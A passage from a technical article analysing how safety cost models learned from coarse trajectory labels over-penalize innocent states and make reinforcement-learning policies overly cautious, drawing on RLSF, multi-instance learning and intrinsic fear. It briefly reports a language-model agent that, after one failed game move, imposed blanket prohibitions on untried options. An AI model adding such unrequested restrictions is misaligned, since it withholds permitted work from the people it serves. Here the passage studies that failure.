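The corollary requires every state-action pair to occur in the labeled data. If a pair is never visited, d_g + d_b is zero and p_safe is undefined. If the long way contained an open drain that none of the 30 robots encountered, the labels would give no reason to assign it a cost. A neural network would still assign the drain some cost based on similar states, but the corollary doesn't cover that estimate. The corollary also assumes that the classifier reaches the optimum in Proposition 2 and that every true cost is 0 or 1. If a crash had a true cost of 5, the learned cost of 1 could permit too many crashes.

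The guarantee requires that no segment containing an unsafe state be labeled safe. In the aisle example, though, the model would still assign X a cost if the evaluator missed 10 of the 40 crashes, because X would have 30 unsafe labels and 10 safe ones. X would stop receiving a cost only if the evaluator missed at least half of the crashes. False alarms do not affect the guarantee, but they add incorrect unsafe labels and can make the over-penalization worse.

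Low and colleagues ran RLSF with labels that break the rule behind these results. Because their evaluator allows a total cost of up to 25, it labels unsafe steps early in a run as safe. Once the total has passed that limit, it labels every later segment a violation, even if nothing unsafe happens in it. In one task, with a simulated car driving in circles, RLSF's policies had an average true cost of 33.8, with a standard deviation of 41.7 across eight training runs. The labels may not be the only reason for the high cost, because a standard Lagrangian method trained with the true cost also averaged more than 25 on some of the tasks, though not on this one.

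### More data from the same policy

Shorter segments generally reduce the number of states wrongly assigned a cost, but more data from the same policy does not. Chirra and colleagues expect fewer such states with either shorter segments or more data, and they add that only single-step segments guarantee zero error.

If the robot keeps driving as it did, about 30% of further runs will pass through the aisle safely and 40% will pass through it and crash. After 10,000 runs, N will have about 3,000 safe visits and 4,000 unsafe ones, and p_safe will still be 0.43. More data makes the estimate more precise, but it remains an estimate of the risk under the old policy. With a new sample of only 100 runs, N would get no penalty by chance about one time in eight. With 10,000 runs, this would almost never happen.

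Theory on learning from wrong labels shows when the expectation would be correct. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) study labels that flip with a probability that varies by example. They show that if this probability is below 1/2 for every example, a learner that approaches the best possible classifier for the corrupted labels also approaches the best one for the correct labels. If ρ is the highest flip probability, the excess error on correct labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ρ) times the excess error on corrupted ones.

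In the aisle example, the flip probability of an innocent state is the share of its visits that fall in unsafe runs. For S it is 0.40, so the factor is 5 and a classifier with enough data will label S correctly. It is 0.57 for N, 0.60 for B and 0.83 for K, so most of the labels on these three states are wrong. A classifier that fits those labels better will misclassify the states more consistently.

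A more optimistic result comes from *multi-instance learning*, in which labels apply to groups of examples and one positive example makes the whole group positive. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (2011) cites a theorem that Blum and Kalai proved in 1998. By this theorem, any type of rule that can be learned efficiently from examples with random label errors in one direction only can also be learned efficiently from labeled groups. The theorem assumes that the examples in a group are drawn independently from one distribution. Every innocent state would then be equally likely to get a wrong label, and a suitable cutoff could separate all of them from the unsafe ones. But states in a trajectory are far from independent (a robot reaches X only after a skid), so the states closest to the danger get the most wrong labels.

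A lower cutoff could still make more data useful. With error-free labels, p_safe is exactly 0 for an unsafe state and above 0 for any state that occurs in at least one safe segment. In the example, a cutoff of 0.1 would assign a cost only to X. With more runs, rarely visited innocent states would also appear in safe segments, and the cutoff could be lower still. But a lower cutoff leaves less room for evaluator mistakes. At 0.1, missing 5 of the 40 crashes would be enough for X to be treated as safe, compared with 20 at RLSF's cutoff. *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016), a survey of the field, describes a similar weakness in a method called diverse density, where a single negative example near the positive ones can hurt performance.

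### Data from a changing policy

In RLSF, the agent improves between rounds of labeling, so the policy being sampled changes. This can correct the costs if the new policy visits the same states and leaves them safely. Ten more safe trips through the aisle would bring N to 40 safe and 40 unsafe visits, which is enough for a cost of zero. B would need 4 more recoveries and K would need 32. Every recovery passes through all three states, so 32 recoveries would bring all three costs to zero.

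Chirra and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the policy avoids any region whose cost the model overestimates, so it never collects the data that would correct the mistake. An underestimated cost tends to correct itself, because the policy visits the region and receives new labels.

They suggest this loop as one reason policies became too cautious when the method kept only about two rounds of labeled data. The other reason they suggest is that discarding old labels makes the model forget what it learned from them. Their finding supports keeping more data, but the extra data came from earlier policies that behaved differently, so the finding is not evidence that more runs from a single policy would help.

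RLSF's rule for choosing which runs to label can also keep wrong costs from being corrected. To save effort, RLSF shows the evaluator only *novel* trajectories, which contain at least a set number of states that are not yet in the labeled data. It groups similar states to decide which are new. In the aisle example, the first few runs could easily cover all seven states, and no later run would then count as novel. If the robot subsequently learned to recover from every skid, the evaluator would never see those recoveries, and the cost of K would stay at 1. In larger tasks, a familiar state can still gain labels when it appears in a run with enough new states. But the rule selects runs for their unlabeled states, and the innocent states that need correcting already have labels, most of them wrong.

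### Shorter segments

Shorter segments help because an unsafe label then reaches fewer states. Suppose the evaluator divides each of the robot's runs in two after its second state, so that S-N-K-B-X becomes S-N and K-B-X. The first part is always safe, which clears the aisle. K and B still share their part with the crash, and their costs do not change. Other ways of dividing the runs give different results:

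| Division of the runs | Labels needed | p_safe of S | p_safe of N | p_safe of K | p_safe of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| In two, after the second state | 200 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| In two, after the third state | 148 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Every two states | 220 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Every state | 368 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(A run of three states stays whole when the division comes after the third. L and G have a p_safe of 1 throughout, and X has 0.)

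Dividing an existing segment further can raise an innocent state's p_safe but cannot lower it, because every piece of a safe segment is safe. Shorter segments can lower it, however, if their boundaries move. With segments of three states, the model assigns a cost to B but not to K. Segments of two reverse this, because 28 robots went straight from the skid to the crash. K's p_safe is therefore lower with the shorter segments, even though they require 72 more labels. An innocent state's p_safe depends on whether a boundary falls between it and the violation, and a fixed segment length leaves that to chance.

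Smaller pieces remove the errors only if the evaluator also judges each piece solely by what happens in it. A person who has just watched the whole run, as in RLSF, might label the skid before a crash unsafe. RLSF's own labels came from a script, so they could not contain this error.

Chirra and colleagues found that the effect of segment length depends on the task. They varied the length in Point Circle, where the agent must stay between two boundaries, and in Point Goal, where it must avoid small obstacles. The model overestimated costs considerably more in Point Goal, and performance fell significantly as a result. If an agent touches an obstacle for one step in a 1,000-step episode, labeling the whole episode unsafe also labels the 999 safe steps unsafe.

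If each step has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, a safe step in a segment of n steps gets an unsafe label with probability 1 − 0.99^(n−1). This is 17% for segments of 20 steps and just over 50% for segments of 70. From that length on, the cutoff fails altogether, and a model with enough data assigns a cost to every safe state, including those nowhere near a hazard. Real violations cluster, which raises this limit for an average state. But for a state such as K, which nearly always comes just before a violation, even a segment of two steps can be too long.

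### The share of unsafe runs

The start state S appears once in every run, so its p_safe is the share of runs that are safe, which is 0.60 in the example. If more than half of the runs were unsafe, the model would assign a cost to S as well. Leaving out the 30 runs that took the long way would have this effect. Only 30 of the remaining 70 runs are safe, so the p_safe of S would fall to 0.43, even though the environment and the true cost function had not changed.

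No robot can avoid a cost on S, so with a budget of zero, no policy is feasible any more. A Lagrangian method would keep raising its multiplier λ without ever satisfying the constraint. Corollary 1 still holds, but only because there are no feasible policies for it to apply to.

The same thing happens to any state that is equally common in safe and unsafe runs, such as driving straight ahead on an empty road. Its p_safe reflects only how often the policy failed overall. Early in training, when most runs are unsafe, a model can therefore assign a cost to ordinary behavior throughout the task. Gelo and colleagues' method learns from a fixed dataset and does not copy labels, but they warn of a related risk, that too many unsafe runs in the dataset may lead to overly conservative policies.

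Failure rates close to one half are common enough for this to matter. Ma and colleagues tested three robot policies on ten long manipulation tasks, with 500 runs per policy. The policies failed in 18.6%, 38.6% and 46.2% of their runs. These failures to complete the task were not necessarily dangerous, and the detectors do not use a cutoff of 1/2. If a cost model copied the labels from the least successful policy, a state equally common in failed and successful runs would have a p_safe of 0.54. RLSF's rule would assign a cost to that state if failed runs spent just 17% more time in it than successful ones.

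## When the labels cannot separate a violation from what surrounds it

Label copying assigns a cost to the skid K, but the exact loss would not. X is the only state that never occurs in a safe run, so the 40 crashes can only be attributed to X. The learning rule caused this error, and a better rule corrects it. Sometimes, though, the labels are consistent with several answers, and a better rule can't determine which one is right.

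Suppose the data lacked the eight runs in which the robot skidded and recovered. Of the 92 runs left, only the crashes contain K, B or X. The table shows how many labels each choice of unsafe states would get wrong.

| States treated as unsafe | Wrong labels, all 100 runs | Wrong labels, without the 8 recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 |
| K | 8 | 0 |
| K and X | 8 | 0 |
| K, B and X | 8 | 0 |
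| B | 36 | 28 |

Without the recoveries, any set that contains K or X fits the labels perfectly, whether or not it also contains B. K and X occur in the same 40 runs, so the exact loss depends on them only through the product p(K) × p(X). If a model starts with p(K) and p(X) equal and adjusts them separately by gradient descent, it will lower them equally. Once it has learned that S and N are safe and gives a skid followed by a crash a 1% chance of being safe, p(K) and p(X) are both 0.1. This is below RLSF's cutoff of 1/2, so both states get a cost.

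If the labels contain no errors, every state in a safe run is safe. A state is certainly unsafe if it occurs in an unsafe run whose other states all occur in safe runs. Every other state in the data could be safe or unsafe, because both are consistent with the labels. Labels alone can never show that a state is safe if it occurs only in unsafe runs, since treating it as unsafe contradicts no label.

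Doomed states are always in this position, because every long enough run from them ends in a violation. That does no harm under a hard budget. But K is innocent, and it is open only because no robot in the 92 runs recovered from a skid, so the labels are the same as they would be if recovery were impossible.

Giving the model actions as well as states corrected some of the copied costs, but here it adds to the ambiguity. The 22 sensible drives show that the aisle itself is safe. Driving through it too fast occurs only in drives that crash, so a cost on that action would also explain all 40 crashes.

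### Testing what the labels settle

Chou and colleagues' method for learning constraints from demonstrations includes a direct test for open states. For each grid cell not already known to be safe, an optimizer sets the cell to safe and searches for an assignment of the other cells that still explains every trajectory. If no such assignment exists, the cell is guaranteed unsafe. Applied to the 92 runs, the test would not guarantee that any state is unsafe, even X, because K could explain every crash. A cost model that penalized only guaranteed unsafe states would then permit crashing, while one that penalized every state not known to be safe would also forbid skidding and braking.

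One of their examples ends in the same tie. A grid of 25 cells has 2^25 possible unsafe sets, or about 34 million. Four safe demonstrations narrow these to 256, and the trajectories that the method infers to be unsafe narrow them to three. Two cells remain uncertain, and no task yields an inferred unsafe trajectory that passes through one but not the other.

When possible, the method avoids such ties by changing a safe demonstration at a single point. If the changed trajectory is unsafe, the new point must be the reason. A learner with a fixed set of recorded runs can't choose its comparisons this way and needs other information. Chou and colleagues allow for a prior preference, such as one for unsafe regions with smooth outlines. The time of the first violation would be more useful because it would identify X and show that every state before it was safe, but an evaluator who supplies that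 time is no longer giving a coarse label.

### Bags and instances

The general form of this problem is called *multi-instance learning* or *multiple-instance learning*. Each labeled group is a *bag*, its members are *instances*, and a bag with no positive instance is negative. Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez introduced the setting in 1997. In a standard example, a chemist knows whether a molecule binds to a protein, but not which of the molecule's many possible shapes does the binding. For a cost model, the trajectory is the bag, its states are the instances, and "positive" means unsafe.

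*Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?* (Jang and Kwon, 2024) shows that a neural network can learn to predict the labels of bags without learning to predict those of instances, depending partly on how it combines its predictions for the instances. In the aisle example, a model that assigns cost only to K labels all 92 runs correctly. It would do equally well on new runs from a policy that never recovers, so testing it on held-out runs would not reveal that it is wrong about both K and X.

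Doran and Ray (2014), in *Learning Instance Concepts from Multiple-Instance Data with Bags as Distributions*, give a condition under which instance labels can be learned. For every negative instance, at least some fixed fraction q of its occurrences must be in negative bags. For a cost model, at least a fraction q of the visits to every innocent state must be in safe runs. In the full aisle data, K has the lowest fraction, with 8 of its 48 visits in safe runs, or about 0.17.

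Their bound on the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/q. If only one skid in 41 ended in a recovery, the bound would be about seven times as large as if eight in 48 did. At q = 0 there is no bound. Doran and Ray illustrate this case with a search for pictures of spoons in a collection where spoons and forks appear only together. There is then no way to tell from the labels whether the user wants spoons or forks.

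The strategy behind their theorem considers only classifiers that get every negative label right and picks the one with the fewest errors on the positive labels. On the full data, it penalizes X alone. On the 92 runs, it penalizes K, B and X, so it treats every undecided case as unsafe. The theorem also assumes that examples are sampled independently. States from one trajectory are not, although Doran and Ray saw little effect from correlation within bags in their experiments.

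Copied labels work better for ranking instances than for classifying them. In simulations where q was 0.1 for every negative instance, a standard classifier trained on copied labels never reached 50.2% accuracy, however much data it had. But with enough data, the same kind of classifier ranked positive instances above negative ones in 95% of pairs. On 12 image-recognition tasks, copying labels was less accurate than specialized methods but ranked instances about as well as the best of them. Those images showed different objects against the same backgrounds, so the condition on q probably held. In the aisle example without the recoveries, ranking fails too, because K, B and X all have a p_safe of zero.

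*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) applies multiple-instance learning to safety costs, but its bags contain whole trajectories instead of states. It also uses "negative" the other way round, for bags drawn from unsafe trajectories. It trains the cost model to give these bags a higher total cost than bags drawn from an unlabeled mixture of safe and unsafe trajectories. This objective favors a cost on any state that is more common in the unsafe bags. If the unsafe bags came from the 40 crashes and the mixture came from all 100 runs, training would keep raising the cost of K, since every crash passes through it and no run does so twice. The eight recoveries would not prevent this, so the problem here is the objective, not the data.

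### Costs that spread through shared features

So far each state has had its own cost. A neural network instead computes the cost from features of the state, such as speed or a camera image, and similar features tend to produce similar costs. Suppose the robot's network receives one number for wheel slip and another for contact force. Wheel slip occurs at K, B and X, and contact only at X. In the 92 runs, wheel slip alone predicts every label. If the network relies on wheel slip, it will also assign a cost to a slight slip on a wet ramp far from the aisle, even if no run visited the ramp. Shared features can also help, because safe runs with wheel slip on the ramp would lower the cost of the skid in the aisle.

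The same confusion occurs in image recognition, where networks trained only on labels for whole images often mistake an object's usual surroundings, such as the tracks under a train, for the object. In *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016) started with a network that had been trained on 1.2 million labeled images and had to draw a box around each object. They used the network's internal features to group the image regions it had picked out, and a person marked which groups showed the object. The marking took a few clicks per class and less than six hours for 1,000 classes.

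In 182 classes, at least one group was a distractor. Removing the distractors raised the share of correct boxes from 42% to 80% for speedboats and from 32% to 60% for snowmobiles, though the average gain over the 182 classes was only 4.9%. The network's features already distinguished snowmobiles from snow, but the network had no way to determine which of the two the label referred to. A person supplied that information in seconds.

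More images of the same kind may not help. *The effect of scene context on weakly supervised semantic segmentation* (2019) found that, for boats, a method that assigns a class to every pixel labeled almost 70% of background pixels as "boat". For trains, the share was over 45%. A second method trained with additional images of every class had similar results for both, although the extra images helped with some other classes, such as bottles. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends collecting images of rails without trains, which corresponds to adding safe runs that contain a skid.

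Better training can remove part of the confusion. *Separate and Conquer* (2024) measures it as the number of false positives per true positive, and reports a ratio 79% lower for boats and 21% lower for trains than with an earlier method. The new method's ratio over all classes was still 0.23. Such improvements are possible because real images usually include some that show the object or its usual background without the other. Many precursors may likewise sometimes occur without a violation, but a state from which the current policy never recovers is always followed by one under that policy.

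### When a teacher stops the run

Stop signals leave a similar ambiguity, even though each has an exact time. In the model by Poletti and colleagues, the probability of a stop depends on the discounted cost the teacher expects from the current state onwards, so a stop can mean a small cost now or a larger one later. Only the product of the cost and the teacher's caution α appears in the formula, so stops don't determine the size of the cost unless α is known.

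Poletti and colleagues handle this uncertainty with Bayesian inference. The cost is a weighted sum of features, which they take from the last hidden layer of the network that predicts the agent's reward. The learner starts with an exponential prior over the weights and updates it from the stops and the runs without a stop. It does this with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which samples weights in proportion to their probability. They then train the policy on the reward minus the estimated cost.

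An exponential prior favors small costs, which can lead the model to penalize precursors. If the teacher's γ is 0.8, a cost of 1 at the next state and a cost of 0.8 at the current one explain a stop equally well. When each state has its own weight, the prior makes the second explanation more probable because its total cost is smaller, so the model assigns the cost to the state where the teacher intervened.

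In their simulation, an agent had to reach a goal among five hazards. After 100 rounds of feedback, with ten responses per round, it collected about five times as much reward as the best agent trained without feedback. The simulated teacher's stops followed the same formula that the learner used to interpret them, but a real teacher's stops may not. The reward comparison also does not show whether the learned cost extended beyond the hazards to the states around them.

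The study with human volunteers, described earlier, was a lenient test of the formula. Poletti and colleagues fixed α at 1 and compared people's answers with the model's stops for four values of γ between 0.7 and 0.98. A different value of γ could fit each episode, but a learner needs to know which value to use.

A wrong γ can produce over-penalization by itself. Suppose a robot is certain to reach a violation of cost 1 in d steps, and the teacher's γ is 0.98. The teacher's expected cost is then 0.98^d. If the learner assumes γ = 0.8, it can reproduce the teacher's stops exactly by adding a cost to each state on the way:

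c(d) = 0.98^d − 0.8 × 0.98^(d−1) = 0.18 × 0.98^(d−1).

The last state before the violation gets a cost of 0.18, and the last ten together get about 1.65, which is more than the violation gets. If the learner overestimates γ instead, an exact fit would require negative costs on these states. The model does not allow negative costs, so fitting does not push the costs of these states above zero.

### Early and late stops

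An early stop also removes evidence. Suppose a teacher in the aisle example halts the robot at every skid. All 48 runs that reached K now end there, including the eight that would have recovered. If the learner treats each stop as an unsafe label, K is the only state in those runs that no safe run clears, so the test for open states would wrongly classify it as certainly unsafe. The test assumes that an unsafe label means a violation occurred, but here it means only that the teacher expected one. Because X never appears in the data, the labels give no reason to penalize it.

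If the teacher reacts one step later, the 28 robots that fail to brake crash before it can stop them. The other 20 brake, and the teacher stops them at B. A learner that penalizes the state where the teacher stops a robot would then penalize braking.

Stops that come after the violation cause a different error. Suppose a robot brushes an obstacle and drives on, and the teacher's stop comes half a second later, which is five steps at ten states per second. If nothing costly lies ahead, Poletti and colleagues' formula gives a stop there a probability of zero, so the learner can fit it only by assigning a cost to that state or to later ones, all of them innocent. The states just before the contact get no cost, but the contact itself may get none either. A learner that treated every moment before the stop as approved would even mark the contact as safe.

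What happens after the teacher steps in also matters. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes supervisors who override the agent's actions when they foresee danger. If a supervisor takes over at K, brakes and drives on to G, the run shows that the skid was recoverable, which a reset at K would not have shown.

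## Overly cautious policies and lost recovery routes

Copied labels give the aisle N, the skid K and braking B the same cost as the crash X. With a budget of zero, the robot can only take the long way. Driving through the aisle at a sensible speed never ends in a crash, but entering N already exceeds the budget.

The loss in performance depends on the reward. Suppose the aisle route earns 10 and the long way earns 6. Under the true costs, the best policy always takes the aisle and earns 10. Under the learned costs, it takes the long way and earns 6. A soft budget recovers only part of the difference. If the robot takes the aisle in one run out of five, always at a sensible speed, its expected learned cost is 0.2 and its average reward is 6.8. A designer who sets a budget of 0.2 means to tolerate some crashes, but this robot spends the whole budget on aisle trips that don't risk a crash.

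### The choice in a skid

A skidding robot has already incurred the cost of K, so only later costs can affect its next move. The table gives their total.

| What the robot does from K | Learned cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does not brake | 1 | 1 |
| Brakes and always holds the brake | 1 | 0 |
| Brakes, but releases too early in 60% of cases | 1.6 | 0.6 |

The cost model assigns perfect braking the same cost as crashing, so the robot has no reason to brake. If the robot still releases the brake as often as it did in the 100 runs, the model assigns braking a higher cost than not braking, because the robot incurs the cost of B every time and also the cost of X in 60% of cases. Under the true costs, braking is better in both cases.

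A large enough reward for reaching the goal can still make braking worthwhile. If the goal is worth g and the multiplier is λ, the unreliable braker's expected return is 0.4g − 1.6λ if it brakes and −λ if it crashes, so braking is better only when λ is below two thirds of g. For a robot that releases the brake in only 10% of cases, the limit is 9g. The learned cost thus discourages braking most in robots that still need to practice it. At B, the costs favor holding the brake over releasing it, but a robot that never brakes does not reach B.

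A cost model that also takes actions as inputs removes part of the problem. As calculated earlier, it assigns a cost of 1 to starting to brake, failing to brake and releasing early, and 0 to holding. If it also assigns 1 to the crash itself, the total cost is 1 for perfect braking and 2 for not braking. For the unreliable braker, braking still has a cost of 2.2. Braking would have a lower cost than not braking only if it held the brake in more than half of its attempts.

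Real recoveries usually take more than one step, which makes recovering look even worse than crashing. If the robot has to pass through ten states that each have a cost of 1 to regain control, the recovery has a total cost of 10, while a crash that ends the episode has a total cost of 1.

A robot that always takes the long way doesn't need to brake unless something makes it skid there. If the long way is wet one day, the robot's caution makes it less safe, because it will skid without having learned to recover.

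### When no policy is feasible

If the long way were blocked, the learned costs would leave no feasible policy under a zero budget, even though driving slowly through the aisle would still be safe. A cost on the start state S also makes every policy infeasible under that budget, even when every route is open.

In a Lagrangian method, the multiplier then follows the rule

λ ← λ + η(J − c_max),

where J is the policy's expected learned cost and η is a step size. With a cost of 1 on S, J is at least 1 for every policy. If the budget is zero and η is 0.01, λ rises by at least 0.01 per round and passes 100 within 10,000 rounds.

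The cost on S is the same for every route, so it does not directly favor any of them. The damage comes from the growing multiplier λ. The aisle gives 4 more reward than the long way but has 1 more learned cost, so the robot prefers the long way once λ exceeds 4. At λ = 100, even a penalized state that the robot enters in only one run out of a hundred outweighs a reward of 1. By then the policy is mostly minimizing the learned cost, including its errors. Capping λ would stop its growth, but the constraint would still be impossible to satisfy.

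If the model assigns a cost to ordinary states throughout a task, it can give the policy an incentive to crash. For example, if each step has a cost of 1 and 100 steps remain in an episode, continuing safely adds a cost of 100, while a crash that ends the episode adds only 1.

### Avoided states keep their costs

Once the robot always takes the long way, it collects no further evidence about the aisle. After another 1,000 runs, S would have 1,060 safe visits out of 1,100. N would still have 30 safe visits and 40 unsafe ones, and its cost would still be 1. Chirra and colleagues described this feedback loop.

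Organization theorists call the same pattern the *hot stove effect*, because someone burned by a hot stove may avoid cold ones too. Denrell and March (2001) showed in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially if those options are risky or unfamiliar.

Chance alone can start the process. Suppose a robot crashes on 40% of its trips through the aisle, too few for RLSF's rule to assign N a cost in the long run. After three trips, there is a 35% chance that at least two ended in a crash, in which case N gets a cost. If the robot never goes back, N keeps that cost permanently. If the robot made 100 trips regardless of any cost assigned along the way, the chance that N had a cost at the end would be under 2%.

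The bias can arise even when a learner only reduces its sampling of an option after bad results, without avoiding it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) considers a learner who samples an option twice, then ten more times if the first average is positive but only once more if it is negative. The payoffs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner's final average has an expected value of −0.14 and is below zero in 59% of cases, because ten new samples dilute a lucky start much more than one new sample dilutes an unlucky start. The bias eventually disappears if the learner keeps sampling.

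Further sampling alone would not clear the aisle in the original data, because its cost there reflects how the robot drove rather than chance. The robot has to return and drive better. Denrell and March point out that slower or less precise learning protects against the bias by keeping good options from being dismissed too soon, but also makes the learner persist with bad ones. If the aisle really were dangerous, sending the robot back to check would cause crashes.

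*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop in a reinforcement learning agent on a small grid representing an island. The agent had to reach a goal without entering the water, which brought a penalty and ended the episode. It learned with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the future reward of each action. After early failures, the network gave low values to actions everywhere on the island. The agent then moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the episode timed out at 100 steps. A second agent, which also received each square's distance to the nearest water, explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal.

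The penalty in this experiment was correct, since it applied only to water. The experiment therefore shows that a network can spread caution to safe states and stop exploring even without label copying. Copied labels would add wrong penalties.

Mani and colleagues' remedy is to give the policy information about precursors without penalizing it for visiting them. After each episode, they label every state with the number of steps until the first violation, up to a limit. A second network learns to predict these numbers, and the policy receives the predictions as an extra input. In their tests on robot-hand control, driving and two navigation tasks, agents with this input learned faster and had fewer violations during training than agents using the same algorithms without it. The method requires the time of each violation, which a trajectory label does not include.

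Policies often keep costs low by doing little. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that several competing methods reduced their costs by staying in safe regions and not finishing the task. One failure can also lead an agent to rule out untested options, as happened in one case from *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a test of how language-model agents learn in unfamiliar games. An agent playing a gem-crafting game had tried one fusion, jade with opal, and got worthless slag. The instructions it carried into a later episode prohibited all second- and third-tier fusions, including untried combinations.

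### Returns with learned costs

Chirra and colleagues measured how much performance RLSF loses by comparing it with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard Lagrangian method, trained with the true cost function. RLSF trains its policies with the same method, so the main difference is the cost function. They reported the best run with the true costs but the mean of six runs for RLSF, which makes RLSF look worse than it is.

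The last column of the table is a rough correction, based on the spread of the six runs implied by the reported standard errors. If the runs are normally distributed, the best of six is on average about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean.

| Task | Labels | Return with true costs, best run | Return with RLSF, mean | Return with RLSF, estimated best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | trajectory | 45.26 | 36.42 | 41.9 |
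| Car Circle | trajectory | 14.34 | 9.37 | 12.4 |
| Blocked Swimmer | trajectory | 22.62 | 16.09 | 20.6 |
| HalfCheetah | trajectory | 2,787 | 2,113 | 2,613 |
| Hopper | trajectory | 1,705 | 1,409 | 1,493 |
| Walker2d | trajectory | 2,947 | 2,783 | 2,962 |
| Point Goal | state | 26.16 | 24.65 | 26.5 |
| Car Goal | state | 27.37 | 24.28 | 30.8 |
| Point Push | state | 6.00 | 2.68 | 5.9 |
| Car Push | state | 3.07 | 1.54 | 3.1 |

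The reported figures alone are weak evidence about the effect of copying labels. The largest relative shortfall is in Point Push, where RLSF used state labels and copied none. With the correction, the shortfall nearly disappears in all four tasks with state labels, but RLSF remains 6% to 14% below the best run with true costs in five of the six tasks with trajectory labels.

Over-penalization would produce this pattern, but the two groups of tasks also differ in other ways. All the trajectory-label tasks in the table have a budget of zero, while the state-label tasks have budgets of 35 or 40. The Goal and Push tasks involve obstacles, and the others limit position or speed.

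The violation rates are mixed too. In Car Circle, RLSF violated the constraint on 0.54% of steps, against 0.84% for the run with true costs, and had a lower return. In Point Circle, its return was also lower, but it had more violations, 1.9% against 0.4%, which excess caution alone would not explain.

A smaller experiment by Chirra and colleagues compares mean results under learned and true costs. They trained a four-legged robot called Doggo using a cost model learned by a simple point-shaped agent in the Circle task. Doggo's average return was 2.00, compared with 2.69 under the true costs, and its violation rate was 0.18%, compared with 0.63%. An overly cautious cost model should produce this combination of lower returns and fewer violations. However, there were only three runs for each cost, and the difference in return is less than twice its standard error. The experiment also does not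 test the feedback loop, because the cost model was fixed while Doggo trained.

The segment-length experiment described earlier is more direct evidence that coarse labels lower returns, because it varied the labels within a single task. Larger budgets also raised the return in Car Circle, but that could happen even with an accurate cost model. A script supplied the labels in all these experiments, so none of them shows how human evaluators' false alarms would affect returns.

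A policy can still be too cautious when its training method doesn't estimate a cost for each state. Hoang and colleagues argue that errors in estimated costs can make policies either too cautious or too risky, so their method instead imitates good trajectories and avoids bad ones. When Chirra and colleagues tested it without access to the true costs, its policies for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, never broke the speed limit, but their average return was 257, about an eighth of RLSF's.

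### Costs as an early warning

Penalizing states that lead up to a violation may still be justified. Under the assumptions of Corollary 1, the learned cost is never lower than the true cost. Assigning cost before the violation also lets an agent learn from a near miss.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) argues that overestimated costs are not always harmful. Its method adds a cost to states that resemble high-cost regions already visited, and reduces the addition when the estimates become too high. The paper also argues that the spread of an overestimate is limited, because the policy avoids actions with high estimated costs. In the aisle, this avoidance keeps the robot from learning that N is safe.

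In a skid, the argument for early warning supports a cost on K but not on B. A cost on K discourages the robot from driving too fast through the aisle, and it doesn't affect what the robot does once it is skidding, because that cost applies whatever it does next. A cost on B applies only if the robot brakes, so it discourages the recovery.

An early method based on this idea has the same difficulty. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) tried to stop DQN agents from repeating old mistakes. As an agent improves, catastrophes become rare in its recent training data, so the network forgets how bad they are and the agent returns to them. Their method, *intrinsic fear*, keeps a permanent collection of danger states, which are the last k_r states before every catastrophe, where k_r is the *fear radius*. All other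 states go into a safe collection.

A classifier trains on equal numbers of examples from the two collections and gives each state a danger score F(s) between 0 and 1. When the agent moves to state s', the method subtracts λF(s') from the learning target, or the full λ if the move ends in catastrophe. The multiplier λ, called the fear factor, is phased in gradually and then held fixed. In effect, the method copies the unsafe label to a short window of states instead of the whole trajectory, which requires knowing when the catastrophe happened.

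In one test, an agent on a hill earned more reward for standing higher but died if it walked off the edge. Ordinary DQN agents kept falling off throughout training, while agents with intrinsic fear stopped within 14 runs. The agents with intrinsic fear also did better on three Atari games, but in one of them, Seaquest, they scored higher while dying about as often as the ordinary agents.

The choice of radius mattered in Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. With a short radius, some runs still had many failures, and in those runs the danger score rose only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues therefore used a radius of 20. Most of the states that the short radius flagged were doomed, in the sense used here, so the agent could not act on the penalty. A wider radius warns earlier but also flags innocent states.

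The 100 runs of the aisle example show both effects. With a radius of 1, the danger collection contains K 28 times and B 12 times. The safe collection contains 288 states, including K 20 times and B 8 times. The best-fitting scores are then

F(K) = (28/40) / (28/40 + 20/288) ≈ 0.91,

F(B) = (12/40) / (12/40 + 8/288) ≈ 0.92,

and the aisle itself scores 0. This is a clear improvement on copying the label to the whole run, because the robot can drive through the aisle without a penalty. In a skid, however, perfect braking costs 0.92λ and crashing costs λ, so almost no incentive to brake remains. The robot that releases the brake in 60% of cases pays about 1.52λ for braking. With a radius of 2, the aisle's own score rises to 0.67.

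Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in the danger zone, the fear penalty lowers a well-trained policy's average reward by at most λε. In the aisle example, ε is zero with a radius of 1, because the best policy never skids. With a radius of 2, the danger zone includes N, where the best policy spends one step in three. The bound is then about 0.17 for the fear factor λ = 0.5 that Lipton and colleagues used for the Atari games. For the factor of 40 that they used on the hill, the bound is about 13, which is uninformative because the average reward cannot exceed 1.

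The theorem covers only the policy at the end of training. A robot that is still learning does skid, so the score on B matters even though the best policy never visits B.

### A separate policy for recovery

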